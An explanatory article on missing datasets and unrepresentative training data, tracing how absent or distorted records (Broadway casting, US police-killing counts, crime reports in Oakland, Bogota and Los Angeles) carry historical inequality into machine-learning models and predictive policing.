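# Missing Datasets and Unrepresentative Training Data: How Absent Records Carry Historical Inequality into Machine Learning

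## What a missing dataset is and how it biases a model

A missing dataset is a body of records that arguably should exist but does not, or that its holders withhold. The Nigerian-American artist and researcher Mimi Ọnụọha gave the term this sense in the mid-2010s. She applied it to public life in general, to ask who counts what and who goes uncounted. The idea has since become important in machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program (a "model") learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Where institutions never recorded a group of people, or recorded them only while treating them badly, a model trained on those records reproduces the gap or the mistreatment, and its test scores may not reveal either.

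### The empty filing cabinet

Ọnụọha is a programmer as well as an artist. She told the economist Jon Schwabish on PolicyViz's *Episode #189* that around 2015 she noticed gaps in fields that were otherwise full of data. She began to list the datasets she could not find and put the list on GitHub. A copy on the notes page *Mimi Onouoha — The Library of Missing Datasets* includes poverty and employment statistics that count people behind bars, the mobility of older adults with disabilities, the number of police departments that use phone trackers, and what Spotify pays an artist per play. The list also included civilians killed by police, but she marked that entry as no longer missing after other groups compiled the figures.

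In 2016 Ọnụọha turned the list into a physical object. Miller, in *Finding the blank spots in big data*, describes a plain white metal filing cabinet of empty folders with handwritten labels, such as "Publicly available gun trace data". A second version focused on Black Americans. *The Library of Missing Datasets 2.0* (Ọnụọha, 2018) calls them "both over-collected and under-represented" because they appear in many American records but control very few of them. A group can therefore lack useful data about itself even when others hold plenty of data about it.

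In *The Library of Missing Datasets*, Ọnụọha (2016) writes that "missing" implies "both a lack and an ought". Nobody records how often each door in a city opens, for example, but nobody calls that a missing dataset. She makes the same point in the GitHub text, which she excerpts in *Stories related to missing data*. There she writes that data can fail to exist without being missing, and that the idea makes sense only in a society that routinely collects data. Anyone who calls a dataset missing therefore makes a factual claim (there are no records) and a moral or political one (there should be), and an opponent can dispute either.

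### Four reasons for a gap

Ọnụọha soon moved from listing gaps to asking why they arise, and settled on four reasons. The course notes *From Metadata to Missing Data* quote them from her GitHub text, which gives a corollary for two of them.

Those who have the resources to collect the data lack the incentive. Her example was data on killings by police, which was missing in 2015 in a country with abundant crime statistics. The corollary is that whoever has access to a dataset can often also remove, hide or obscure it. She illustrated this with a study by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who took a dozen researchers to Lowndes County, Alabama, early in the twentieth century to survey the lives of rural Black residents, most of whom the census had left out. The federal labour statistics bureau had agreed to publish the study but never did. Officials cited technical faults in the data, though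 Du Bois believed they disliked the results. When he wrote to ask about the manuscript, the bureau replied that it no longer existed.

Some things are hard to quantify, so people prioritize data that fits their existing collection methods. Her example was American cash held abroad. Banknotes don't leave a trail the way card payments do, so statisticians who badly want to know how much US currency circulates outside the country can model the amount but hardly track it.

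Data can also be missing because collecting them takes more work than they seem worth. In the example she gave Schwabish, sexual harassment and assault, the burden falls on the person who would have to come forward. Many people consider what reporting would put them through and decide they would rather the record did not exist.

Finally, there can be advantages to a dataset not existing. Several American cities issued identity cards so that undocumented residents could have identification, and some of these cities chose not to keep applicants' details for fear that a later government would use them to find those people. Ọnụọha added that this reason is in some way part of the other three, since missing data usually benefits somebody.

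### Broadway: a reason or an excuse?

New York's commercial theatre is a good place to test the list, because its trade body, the Broadway League, counted nearly everything except the race and ethnicity of its performers. *Broadway won't document its dramatic race problem*, Ọnụọha's 2016 article in Quartz, reported that the League kept meticulous records of seats, ticket sales and cast lists for an industry that had grossed more than $6 billion in five years. The League also surveyed the race and ethnicity of its audiences. A representative said it lacked accurate data on performers because ethnicity depends on self-identification.

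The League's own practice undermines this apparent claim that the matter can't be quantified. Theatregoers also identify their own ethnicity, and the League still surveys them on a large scale. Broadway News' *Broadway League releases audience demographic report for 2024-2025* gives 18,533 respondents across 52 productions and puts the share of BIPOC theatregoers (Black, Indigenous and other people of colour) at 34 percent, the highest in thirty years.

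People without an institution behind them have also collected missing data. In 2011 the actor Pun Bandhu lost a rare lead role written for an Asian-American man and complained on Facebook. His post drew nearly 400 comments, and over 100 performers came to a meeting that led to the Asian American Performers Action Coalition (AAPAC). Its members began counting casts by race themselves. They found that white actors held about 80 percent of roles on and off Broadway over seven seasons. In 2014–15, the best season for Asian-American performers, they held 75 of 642 Broadway roles, largely because of a single production, *The King and I*.

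The League had some reason to worry about accuracy. AAPAC's *The Visibility Report* (2024) explains that its researchers look for self-identification in websites, interviews and direct contact with the artist, and that where they find none they go by the role or use their best judgement, so some entries are guesses. But a few wrong guesses cannot change a share of 80 percent by much, and the League's members, who are the theatre owners and producers, could have asked the people they employed. Actors' Equity, the performers' union, has done something similar across the country, and its *Equity Publishes Hiring Bias and Wage Gap Report on Theatre* dates its tracking to 2013. Backstage's *Broadway League Addresses Racism on Broadway + in its Ranks* reports that in 2020 the League itself announced a diversity audit that would extend to casts, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody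 can count them accurately.

Incentive explains the gap better. Audience figures help theatres make money, as Ọnụọha remarked to Schwabish, while cast figures were likely to embarrass them. So the four reasons are unlikely to be four separate causes. Incentive and advantage describe somebody's interests, while difficulty and cost describe the task, and an institution will naturally cite the task when it has an interest in not collecting the data. Two checks help to tell an obstacle from an excuse: whether the institution already collects the same kind of fact, by the same method, about someone else, and whether anyone with fewer resources has managed the job. On Broadway the answer to both is yes. For dollars abroad it is no, so the difficulty there looks real. The cost-benefit reason also depends on whose cost and whose benefit are counted, because AAPAC's volunteers found it worthwhile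 to do a task that a much richer body had left undone. The checks show that the obstacle the League named was not what stopped it, but they don't prove that it meant to hide anything. It may never have thought hard about the matter.

AAPAC's later counts show how such records can be used to track representation. Playbill's *In 2021–22 Broadway Season, Black Actors Saw Large Increase in Representation* reports that white actors held 50.2 percent of Broadway roles that season, close to parity for the first time. Black actors held 40.9 percent of roles, Latino actors 4.1 percent, and Asian actors, the group AAPAC represents, only 3.7 percent. It is impossible to say how much AAPAC's reports contributed to the overall change, since the season followed both the protests of 2020 and a sixteen-month closure.

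### Missing for whom?

Ọnụọha does not think every gap needs to be filled. She once discussed this with undocumented restaurant workers, whose numbers and low pay did not appear in any dataset. They concluded that going public would make the workers' lives harder in the short run, so they left the gap unfilled.

The identity-card files do not exist, and in Ọnụọha's view they should not, so cases like this fit badly with a definition in which missing data ought to exist. *Missing Data*, by Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio, can accommodate them because it defines missing data as information that goes unrecorded despite social and political demands to collect it and make it available. The three scholars include data that is sparse, neglected, contested, hard to access or deliberately removed. During the first Trump administration, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency took climate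 pages off its website, and a group of archivists saved 200 terabytes of government data in case more was removed. The scholars call the concept "relational" because one group always makes the demand of another. Usually citizens demand records from a state, but a state can also demand records that a community guards, in which case the data is missing only from the state's point of view.

On this account, a gap is neither good nor bad in itself, and the analysis turns to who wants the information from whom. This handles the identity cards well, because the files are missing only for an immigration authority. But anyone can demand information, and the three authors concede that groups with quite different ideologies can use the concept. They then tie their own version to social justice, which brings back a judgment about which data ought to exist. The two definitions may be closer than they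 look, since both need an argument for why the records should exist. The relational one also usefully requires naming the people who make that argument.

When demands for data fail, people sometimes collect it themselves. Jungs de Almeida and her co-authors call this counterdata, a term the researcher Seyi Olojo defines as "data that is collected in contestation of a dominant institution or ideology". AAPAC's tallies are a mild example, and a graver one comes from Argentina. In 1980, relatives and human rights groups there petitioned the military government, with more than 12,000 signatures, for a list of the people it had detained and made to disappear. CLAMOR, an organisation based in Brazil, gathered about 7,000 names on its own. When democracy returned, the state's commission of inquiry started its official dataset from that list and counted 8,961 people. The total is still disputed,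 and the mothers' and grandmothers' organisations put it at 30,000.

Jungs de Almeida and colleagues also describe Socorristas en Red, an Argentine feminist network that supported and interviewed 38,116 women having abortions between 2014 and 2019, when official data was scarce because abortion was mostly illegal. The network's figures and years of campaigning both contributed to the debate that ended in legalisation in 2020. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues stress that activists do not expect data to bring about change by itself.

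### Four things that can be absent

Statisticians used the phrase "missing data" in a narrower sense long before Ọnụọha, and the two senses are easy to confuse. A hospital emergency department's records, for example, can be laid out as a table with a row for each patient and a column for each fact.

The smallest kind of missing data is a single empty cell. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) notes that a missing value can appear as "NaN", "NULL" or a question mark, and warns that a value somebody could not obtain means something different from one nobody tried to collect. *What is Hiding in Medicine's Dark Matter?* (2024) cites an anecdotal estimate that more than 90 percent of hospital data is missing, because most fields are irrelevant to any given patient. If a doctor never ordered a test, for example, the cell is empty because there was no result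 to record.

A dataset can also leave out a person entirely. Someone who fell ill and stayed at home has no row, and no blank shows that the row is missing.

A table may also lack a whole column, meaning that a variable is missing for everyone. Frailty scores are a recent addition to emergency records in England, so older records do not contain them for anybody. The Broadway gap was also a missing column, since the League already had cast lists with the performers' names.

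Sometimes there is no table because nobody kept one. Ọnụọha's empty folders represent this case, although her list also includes the other cases.

Entirely missing records are harder to notice than blank cells. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* (2021) distinguishes missingness that an analyst can observe from missingness that the analyst can only infer, and notes that the inferred kind is harder to verify. An analyst can see an empty cell in a table, but a routine check for blanks will not reveal that half the town is absent from it. To notice absent patients, the analyst needs outside information, such as a census showing that a fifth of the district's residents speak a language that almost nobody in the table speaks.

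### Why some gaps mislead and others do not

The damage depends more on why data is missing than on how much is missing. Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data, which *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) reviews for machine learning. Missing values are common in that field. Over 45 percent of the datasets in the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use heavily, have them.

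Data is missing completely at random when its absence is unrelated to any of the values, recorded or not. For example, if a laboratory freezer breaks down and ruins one day's blood samples, the analyst has fewer samples, but those that remain are still representative.

Data is, confusingly, called "missing at random" when the absence depends only on recorded values. Suppose nurses take blood pressure less often from young patients, and every patient's age is on file. A plain average of the recorded pressures will be too high because older patients are overrepresented. The analyst can correct this by averaging within each age group and then weighting the groups by their actual sizes.

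Data is missing not at random when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Fairness and Missing Values* gives the example of a survey question that people with weaker opinions tend to skip. Suppose that of a hundred people, fifty would rate the strength of their opinion at 9 out of 10 and fifty would rate it at 3, so the true average is 6. If forty of the fifty with weaker opinions skip the question, the sixty remaining answers average 8. The error can't be detected from those sixty answers alone. Most methods for filling in blanks assume that data is missing at random, so they may well put something near 8 in the forty empty cells, producing a dataset that looks complete but still has the wrong average.

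The same patterns apply to people who are missing from a dataset entirely. Their absence does little harm if it is due to chance, but if it is due to poverty or fear, the remaining records will mislead an analyst who wants to study that factor.

### How a model is trained and tested

Writers often use a single sentence to explain how gaps in data affect algorithms. For example, Leslie, Briggs and colleagues (2022) write in *Data Justice Stories* that missing data can lead to unrepresentative training data and so exacerbate historical inequalities. This is right, but it leaves out several steps.

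*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the example of a program that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Engineers collect photographs and attach the right answer, called a label, to each one. They set some of the photographs aside as test data and use the rest as training data. The model is a mathematical function, f, with many adjustable settings, and it turns a photograph x into a guess f(x). A loss function gives each guess a penalty, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Training means repeatedly adjusting the settings to reduce the average penalty on the training photographs. The engineers then run the finished model on the test photographs, which were not used in training, and report how often it was right. To compare models from different teams, researchers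 use a benchmark, a fixed test set that everyone shares.

Training and test data normally come from the same collection. But the people the model is later used on may be quite different, and Suresh and Guttag stress that nothing guarantees a match.

Now split the average penalty by group. Let the training set contain n people, of whom n_g belong to group g. Adding up the penalties one group at a time and dividing by n gives

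R(f) = Σ π_g R_g(f)

Here R(f), the risk, is the average penalty over the whole training set. R_g(f) is the average penalty within group g, π_g = n_g / n is the group's share of the training set, and Σ means "add up over all groups". The equation only rewrites the overall average as a weighted sum of the group averages.

If a group's share of the training data is zero, its term in the training risk is zero, however the model performs on its members. Two models that behave identically on everyone in the training set therefore have equal risk, even if one is always right about the absent group and the other is always wrong, so training has no basis for choosing between them. The model may still work for the absent group. If smiles look much the same in every group, for example, what the model learned about them from other groups will carry over. But nobody can check whether it does without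 records of the absent group.

A group with a small share of the training data faces a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of the training set. An adjustment that raises accuracy for that group by 10 percentage points raises overall accuracy by half a point. If the same adjustment lowers accuracy for everyone else by more than about 0.53 points, overall accuracy falls and training discards the adjustment. A sufficiently flexible model may avoid this trade-off by fitting both groups well, but it still has few examples of the smaller group to learn from. This is why a perfectly representative sample can still serve a minority badly, as Suresh and Guttag observe. A group that is 5 percent of the population makes up only 5 percent of such a sample. Engineers can counter this by giving each example from the smaller group extra weight, but only if the dataset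 contains some examples of that group.

Testing can then hide the bias introduced in training. Suppose a thousand people use a model that classifies 950 of them with 95 percent accuracy and the other 50 with 60 percent accuracy. On average, it classifies 902.5 of the 950 and 30 of the 50 correctly, for an overall accuracy of 93.25 percent. The smaller group's error rate is eight times the larger group's (40 percent against 5 percent), but this barely lowers the overall accuracy. If the same gap in the records also keeps those 50 people out of the test set, the reported accuracy rises to 95 percent because the test excludes the people for whom the model works worst.

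Suresh and Guttag recommend reporting results for each group separately, along with averages that give every group equal weight. In this example the equal-weight average is 77.5 percent, which is low enough to attract attention. But results for a group of only fifty people are imprecise. A measured accuracy of 60 percent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. Reporting results by group also requires test data that records which group each person belongs to.

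### What more data can repair, and what it cannot

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, so she collects many more photographs of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He copies her method and adds many more women to his data, but the model's results don't change.

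The smile detector suffered from representation bias. Its training data held too few examples of some of the people it would be used on, and it generalised poorly to them. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images long used as a standard training set and benchmark, has the same problem on a large scale. About 45 percent of its images came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Adding more photographs of South Asian weddings would be a sensible remedy.

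The hiring model had a different fault. Its labels were human assessors' ratings, used as a proxy for how well each candidate could do the job, which nobody had recorded. If assessors underrate women, adding more women to the dataset also adds more unfair ratings. Suresh and Guttag classify this as measurement bias, because a true measure of ability, if one existed, would correct it.

Historical bias remains even when the measurement is perfect and the sample complete, because it comes from the world that the records describe. In 2018 women led 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returns 5 percent women is accurate, but it also repeats the result of a long exclusion. Collecting more data would not change this, since a complete list of all 500 chief executives gives the same 5 percent. Whether a search engine should reflect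 that number is a question about values, and Suresh and Guttag would have the people affected help answer it.

In the risk formula, collecting more records of a neglected group raises its share, π_g, so training does more to reduce R_g, the model's errors on that group. An error is a disagreement with the recorded label, so fewer errors mean better treatment if the labels are sound, but a more exact copy of past unequal treatment if the labels record it. Suresh and Guttag use their diagram of the process to make the same point, that gathering data on more people changes how engineers sample the world but not how the features and labels were produced.

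This is why a complete dataset can be valuable to campaigners and still be bad training data. AAPAC's figures gave Asian-American actors proof of something that producers had been able to dismiss. But if a casting company trained a model on those same seven seasons to predict who gets hired, with every performer present and correctly described, the model would learn that white actors get about four roles in five.

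## United States police records and crime prediction

Researchers also compared the outside counts that filled the police-killings gap on Ọnụọha's list with the official record. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in the medical journal The Lancet, estimated that American police killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018. Government death statistics attributed only about 13,700 of those deaths to police. The other 17,100, or 55.5 percent, were recorded under other causes.

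### What death certificates leave out

The National Vital Statistics System collects every American death certificate. A physician usually fills in the cause of death, but a medical examiner or coroner does so when someone suspects a crime. Software and trained coders then convert the written text into a code from an international list, which has separate codes for deaths at the hands of police. The choice of code depends heavily on the box where the certifier describes how the injury occurred, but the form has no instruction to mention police. If the certifier writes that a man died of a gunshot wound and does not mention that an officer fired, the coders will file the death as an ordinary homicide, and the record will be wrong even though no field is blank.

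Some of these omissions are surely innocent, since the coroner in a small rural county may be a mortician with no forensic training. But the coroner may also be the sheriff, and many medical examiners work for or inside police departments. In a 2011 survey of medical examiners, 22 percent of respondents said an elected or appointed official had pressured them to change a cause or manner of death. The question covered all kinds of deaths, so the survey shows that such pressure exists but not how much of this gap it explains.

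To estimate the gap, the researchers compared the certificates with three databases built from news reports and public records requests. Non-profit groups ran two of them, Fatal Encounters and Mapping Police Violence, and The Guardian ran the third, The Counted, in 2015 and 2016. The researchers took The Counted as their standard because it had a suitable definition of a police killing and lacked the victim's race or ethnicity in only 2 percent of cases. Because it covers only two years, they used a statistical model to compare the other sources wherever they overlapped as well. The model estimated the share of killings that the certificates captured in each state and racial group, and the researchers divided the recorded deaths by that share. If the certificates captured 40 percent of killings, for example, 20 recorded deaths would become an estimated 50.

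The estimates for the 1980s and 1990s are the least reliable. The comparisons begin in 2005, so the figures for those decades rest on the assumption that certifiers missed deaths in much the same pattern then, apart from an adjustment for the share of recorded deaths that involved firearms. The recent figures are more reliable because an earlier study, using a different method, produced similar results for 2015. It matched individual deaths in The Counted to their death certificates and estimated 1,166 killings, of which the certificates captured 524 and The Counted 1,086. The Lancet model estimated that the certificates captured 504 of 1,110 killings.

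Death certificates missed 59.5 percent of police killings of Black people, 56.1 percent for white people, 50.0 percent for Hispanic people and 32.6 percent for people of other races. Because the Black and white figures are close, the official record understates the racial disparity but still shows it. The certificates record about 58 Black deaths for every 100 white deaths, compared with about 63 in the corrected estimates. Adjusted for population and age, the rate at which police killed Black Americans was 3.5 times the rate for white Americans.

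Differences between states distort the figures far more. Death certificates missed 83.7 percent of police killings in Oklahoma and 16.4 percent in Maryland. If police in the two states had killed people at the same rate, the official figures would have shown a rate about five times as high in Maryland. A ranking of states by those figures would partly reflect how coroners record deaths.

### Attempts to keep count

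Fablina Sharara, one of the study's lead authors, said in *More than half of police killings in USA are unreported*, a 2021 release from her research institute, IHME, that there is a conflict of interest when the government responsible for the violence also reports on it. In 2015, FBI director James Comey had conceded that the government could not do that reporting. R Street Institute's *Measured Force* quotes him as saying of the previous month and year, "I cannot tell you how many people were shot by police."

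Yet the FBI did keep records of violence against police. *Part B. Statistical Methods*, a 2025 filing by the bureau, describes its programme on officers killed and assaulted, which covers felonious deaths, accidental deaths and assaults. The Guardian, with far fewer resources, found about 93 percent of the estimated killings by police in 2015. By the checks that worked for Broadway, difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap in the FBI's records of these killings, and weak incentives are a better one. The FBI has a partial defence because it relies on police agencies to submit data voluntarily.

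Low participation has also hampered the FBI's remedy, the National Use-of-Force Data Collection. Launched in 2019, it asks agencies to report every incident in which an officer kills or seriously injures someone or fires at a person. Agencies with no incidents should file a zero each month, so that they can be distinguished from agencies that did not report. In the first year, participating agencies employed 41 percent of the country's sworn officers, according to HSToday, below the 60 percent required by the government's statistical standards. Police Magazine's *FBI May Shut Down UOF Database Over Lack of Agency Participation* (2021) reported a warning from the Government Accountability Office that the programme might have to close by the end of 2022 without publishing any statistics.

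The FBI's use-of-force data collection survived, but it still can't supply the number that Comey lacked. The FBI may publish the data without conditions once coverage reaches 80 percent of officers and nonresponse is no higher than 30 percent. USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force* puts coverage at 80 percent in 2024 and 78 percent in 2025, when 12,035 of 19,277 agencies contributed. It also reports that the bureau has never met the threshold for releasing total counts. Coverage in 2024 appears to meet the 80 percent requirement, but the figure may have been rounded up, or nonresponse may have been too high. The public can learn that about 30 percent of the reported incidents were fatal, but not how many incidents there were.

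The 78 percent figure is a share of officers, not incidents. If departments that use more force are also more reluctant to take part, the data is missing not at random, and the collection could lack much more than 22 percent of incidents.

Other records have since stopped. The National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which opened in December 2023 under an order from President Biden, let agencies check whether a job applicant had a record of misconduct as a federal officer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Justice Department closed the database. The Washington Post, which had logged fatal police shootings since 2015, added no new cases after 2024. Civil society still counts police killings. Police Data Archive's *2025 Police Violence Report* documents more than 1,200 in 2025, using media reports, obituaries and public records. This counterdata has become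 the main national record, and it depends on local reporters continuing to cover each death.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Several companies have built software that learns from police crime records where to send patrols. This practice, called predictive policing, uses recorded crime as a proxy for actual crime, but the two can diverge for reasons unrelated to offenders. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) gives two examples. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed strategy. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

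PredPol, one of the largest vendors, was unusual in publishing its method. It divided a city into small cells and predicted the rate of crime in each with a formula that seismologists had developed for aftershocks:

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here λ_n(t) is the predicted crime rate in cell n at time t, and μ_n is the cell's background rate. The sum runs over earlier crimes recorded there, at times t_i. Each one initially raises the prediction by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no terms for race, income or unrecorded crimes.

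In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac compared police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used answers from a national health survey to estimate how many drug users there were in each part of the city. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as places outside them.

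Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records and noted which cells it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It mostly chose areas where police had already made arrests. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

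The comparison is imperfect because national survey rates may not fit Oakland and some people hide their drug use from interviewers. Arrests also happen where police find people, so open street dealing could explain part of the concentration. None of this seems likely to account for a factor of 200.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac let the predictions affect the records. They assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to the data for later predictions. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted cells kept growing.

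As The Markup (2021) pointed out, none of this involved predictions that a police force had received. PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good answer for PredPol's product, but the company also concedes the general point, since it was leaving out drug offences to avoid the bias that Lum and Isaac had found.

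### The urn

Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 percent figure in their second simulation. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that a feedback loop can arise even if officers find no more crime than is really there.

In a simplified model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and spends the day in the area of that colour. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A on a day in A and λ_B on a day in B, where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. After each discovery the officer adds another ball of that area's colour.

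Let x be the share of red balls. The officer adds a red ball with probability xλ_A, the chance of going to A times the chance of finding a crime there. The probability of adding a black ball is (1 − x)λ_B. So when a new ball does go in, the chance that it is red is

p = xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

If p is smaller than x, the share of red balls tends to fall. Subtracting x from both sides gives

p − x = x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

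Suppose the true rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. Then λ_A − λ_B is negative, so the right-hand side is below zero for every mixture of red and black balls. The drift is always away from A and stops only when all the balls are one colour. Ensign and colleagues show that in the long run the share of red balls goes to zero with probability 1, so all the patrols end up in B, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would have sent the officer to A on 47.6 percent of days.

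The record counts each area's crime rate twice. B has slightly more crime, so each visit there adds slightly more balls on average, and those balls then bring more visits. Sending an officer to B every day would be the best way to discover as many crimes as possible, but it would leave A's residents with no patrols, even though A has nearly half of the crime in this example.

When the two rates are equal, there is no drift, and the long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The officer could therefore patrol two identical areas indefinitely without learning that they are identical.

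This theorem describes the long run, and the process can be very slow. With rates of 10 and 11 percent and an even starting split, the urn must grow more than ten-billion-fold before A's share falls to about a tenth. The process speeds up if the rates differ more or if old records expire, since new discoveries then make up more of the total. PredPol trained on a limited window of recent data, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

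Residents' reports weaken the loop because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose reports also arrive at the true rates, and discoveries and reports get equal weight. On an average day, A then gains 0.05x + 0.05 and B gains 0.055(1 − x) + 0.055. The share of red balls, x, settles at 46.4 percent, where it equals A's share of the total gain. The correct figure is 47.6 percent, so the result is an error of about one percentage point instead of a complete collapse. The error grows when the areas differ more. With true rates of 10 and 20 percent, A would get 26.8 percent of patrols instead of the correct 33.3 percent.

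The strength of the feedback loop depends on whether the public reports a crime or police discover it. Victims and witnesses report around 80 percent of all crimes known to police, and officers on the scene report only about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The loop should therefore be weak for burglary, but it could be strong for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police.

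Ensign and colleagues also found a way to cancel this effect. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second draw shows the other colour. A discovery in A now enters the record with probability xλ_A(1 − x), and one in B with probability (1 − x)λ_B x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls are added in the correct ratio of λ_A to λ_B. If police spend 90 percent of their time in an area, for example, the department would discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. It would keep all reports from residents. The filter works on a program's inputs, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code. In simulations with PredPol, the predictions then fluctuated around the correct rate, though with considerable noise.

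The correction requires records that separate what officers discovered from what residents reported. It also depends on reports following the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues say it may no longer work if they don't.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Victims' reports to the police often do not follow the true crime rate. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested the main defence offered by vendors of predictive policing software, that it learns from victims' reports and so avoids the bias in arrests. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes the results by district, which few cities do. Across districts, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had told the police.

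The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these figures and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model selected as hot spots the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime. The model trained on all crimes selected about the right number in every district. In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, the model trained on reported crimes selected only 20.4 percent of the right number. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, it selected 126.1 percent of the right number. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before this model would flag it.

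The error here comes entirely from missing reports, not from a feedback loop or misconduct by officers. It harms people by sending some districts more police than their crime warrants and leaving others without protection.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This gave roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong places. The division raises every cell in a district by the same factor, so it cannot show where in the district the unreported crimes happened. Finding that out would take a representative survey in each of several hundred small areas. The test was also favourable to the method, because the researchers knew the true reporting rates, which a police department normally would not know.

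No one can safely guess which neighbourhoods report less crime. Isaac cites a long-run American study in which non-white victims were much less likely to go to the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite another in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any pairing, at 44 percent. Police can also turn complaints away. The 2024 study of under-reporting could not separate crimes that nobody reported from crimes that police declined to record, because local forces rarely release that information.

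Researchers are still trying to find the gaps using the records themselves. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, analysed more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City. Their method groups areas with similar records and flags those that differ from their peers in the timing or type of incidents. They present it as a way to decide where to investigate. A flagged area might have unreported crime or might just be unusual, and they say that only outside evidence, such as a victim survey, can show which.

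### The Los Angeles experiment

All of this evidence on prediction comes from simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, provides the main field evidence on racial bias, and it conflicts with the simulations. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to read the study carefully but not to dismiss it, since its design was strong.

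Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. On days chosen at random, an algorithm selected the boxes using reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. On the other days a police analyst selected them, and the officers did not know which method had been used. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either overall (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests and crime inside the boxes both roughly doubled on algorithm days. Arrests per reported crime were about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and lower in the third.

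The experiment also casts some doubt on the assumption that more patrols must mean more arrests, because total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols.

But the trial compared an algorithm with an analyst. If both sent officers to the same over-policed streets, the arrests would look the same on algorithm days and analyst days, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Each division also got twenty boxes whoever drew the map, so the trial could not detect a shift of patrols from one division to another. A feedback loop would have been just as hard to detect, because the two methods alternated day by day in the same streets and any distortion that built up in the crime records would have been present under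 both. The study counted arrests but not stops or searches, and a non-significant result does not prove that there was no difference.

The trial supports only the claim that software trained on reported property crime did not detectably change who was arrested, compared with what analysts were already doing. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a system used arrests or discretionary crimes, so they largely agree with Lum and Isaac about drug arrests.

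### Baltimore and current use

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's published method with two versions of hot-spot mapping, an older approach based on maps of recent crime. The study simulated 300 days in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five it also had the smallest gap between the average share of police in Black and in white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight, usually faster than under the older methods, so the smaller racial gap might not last.

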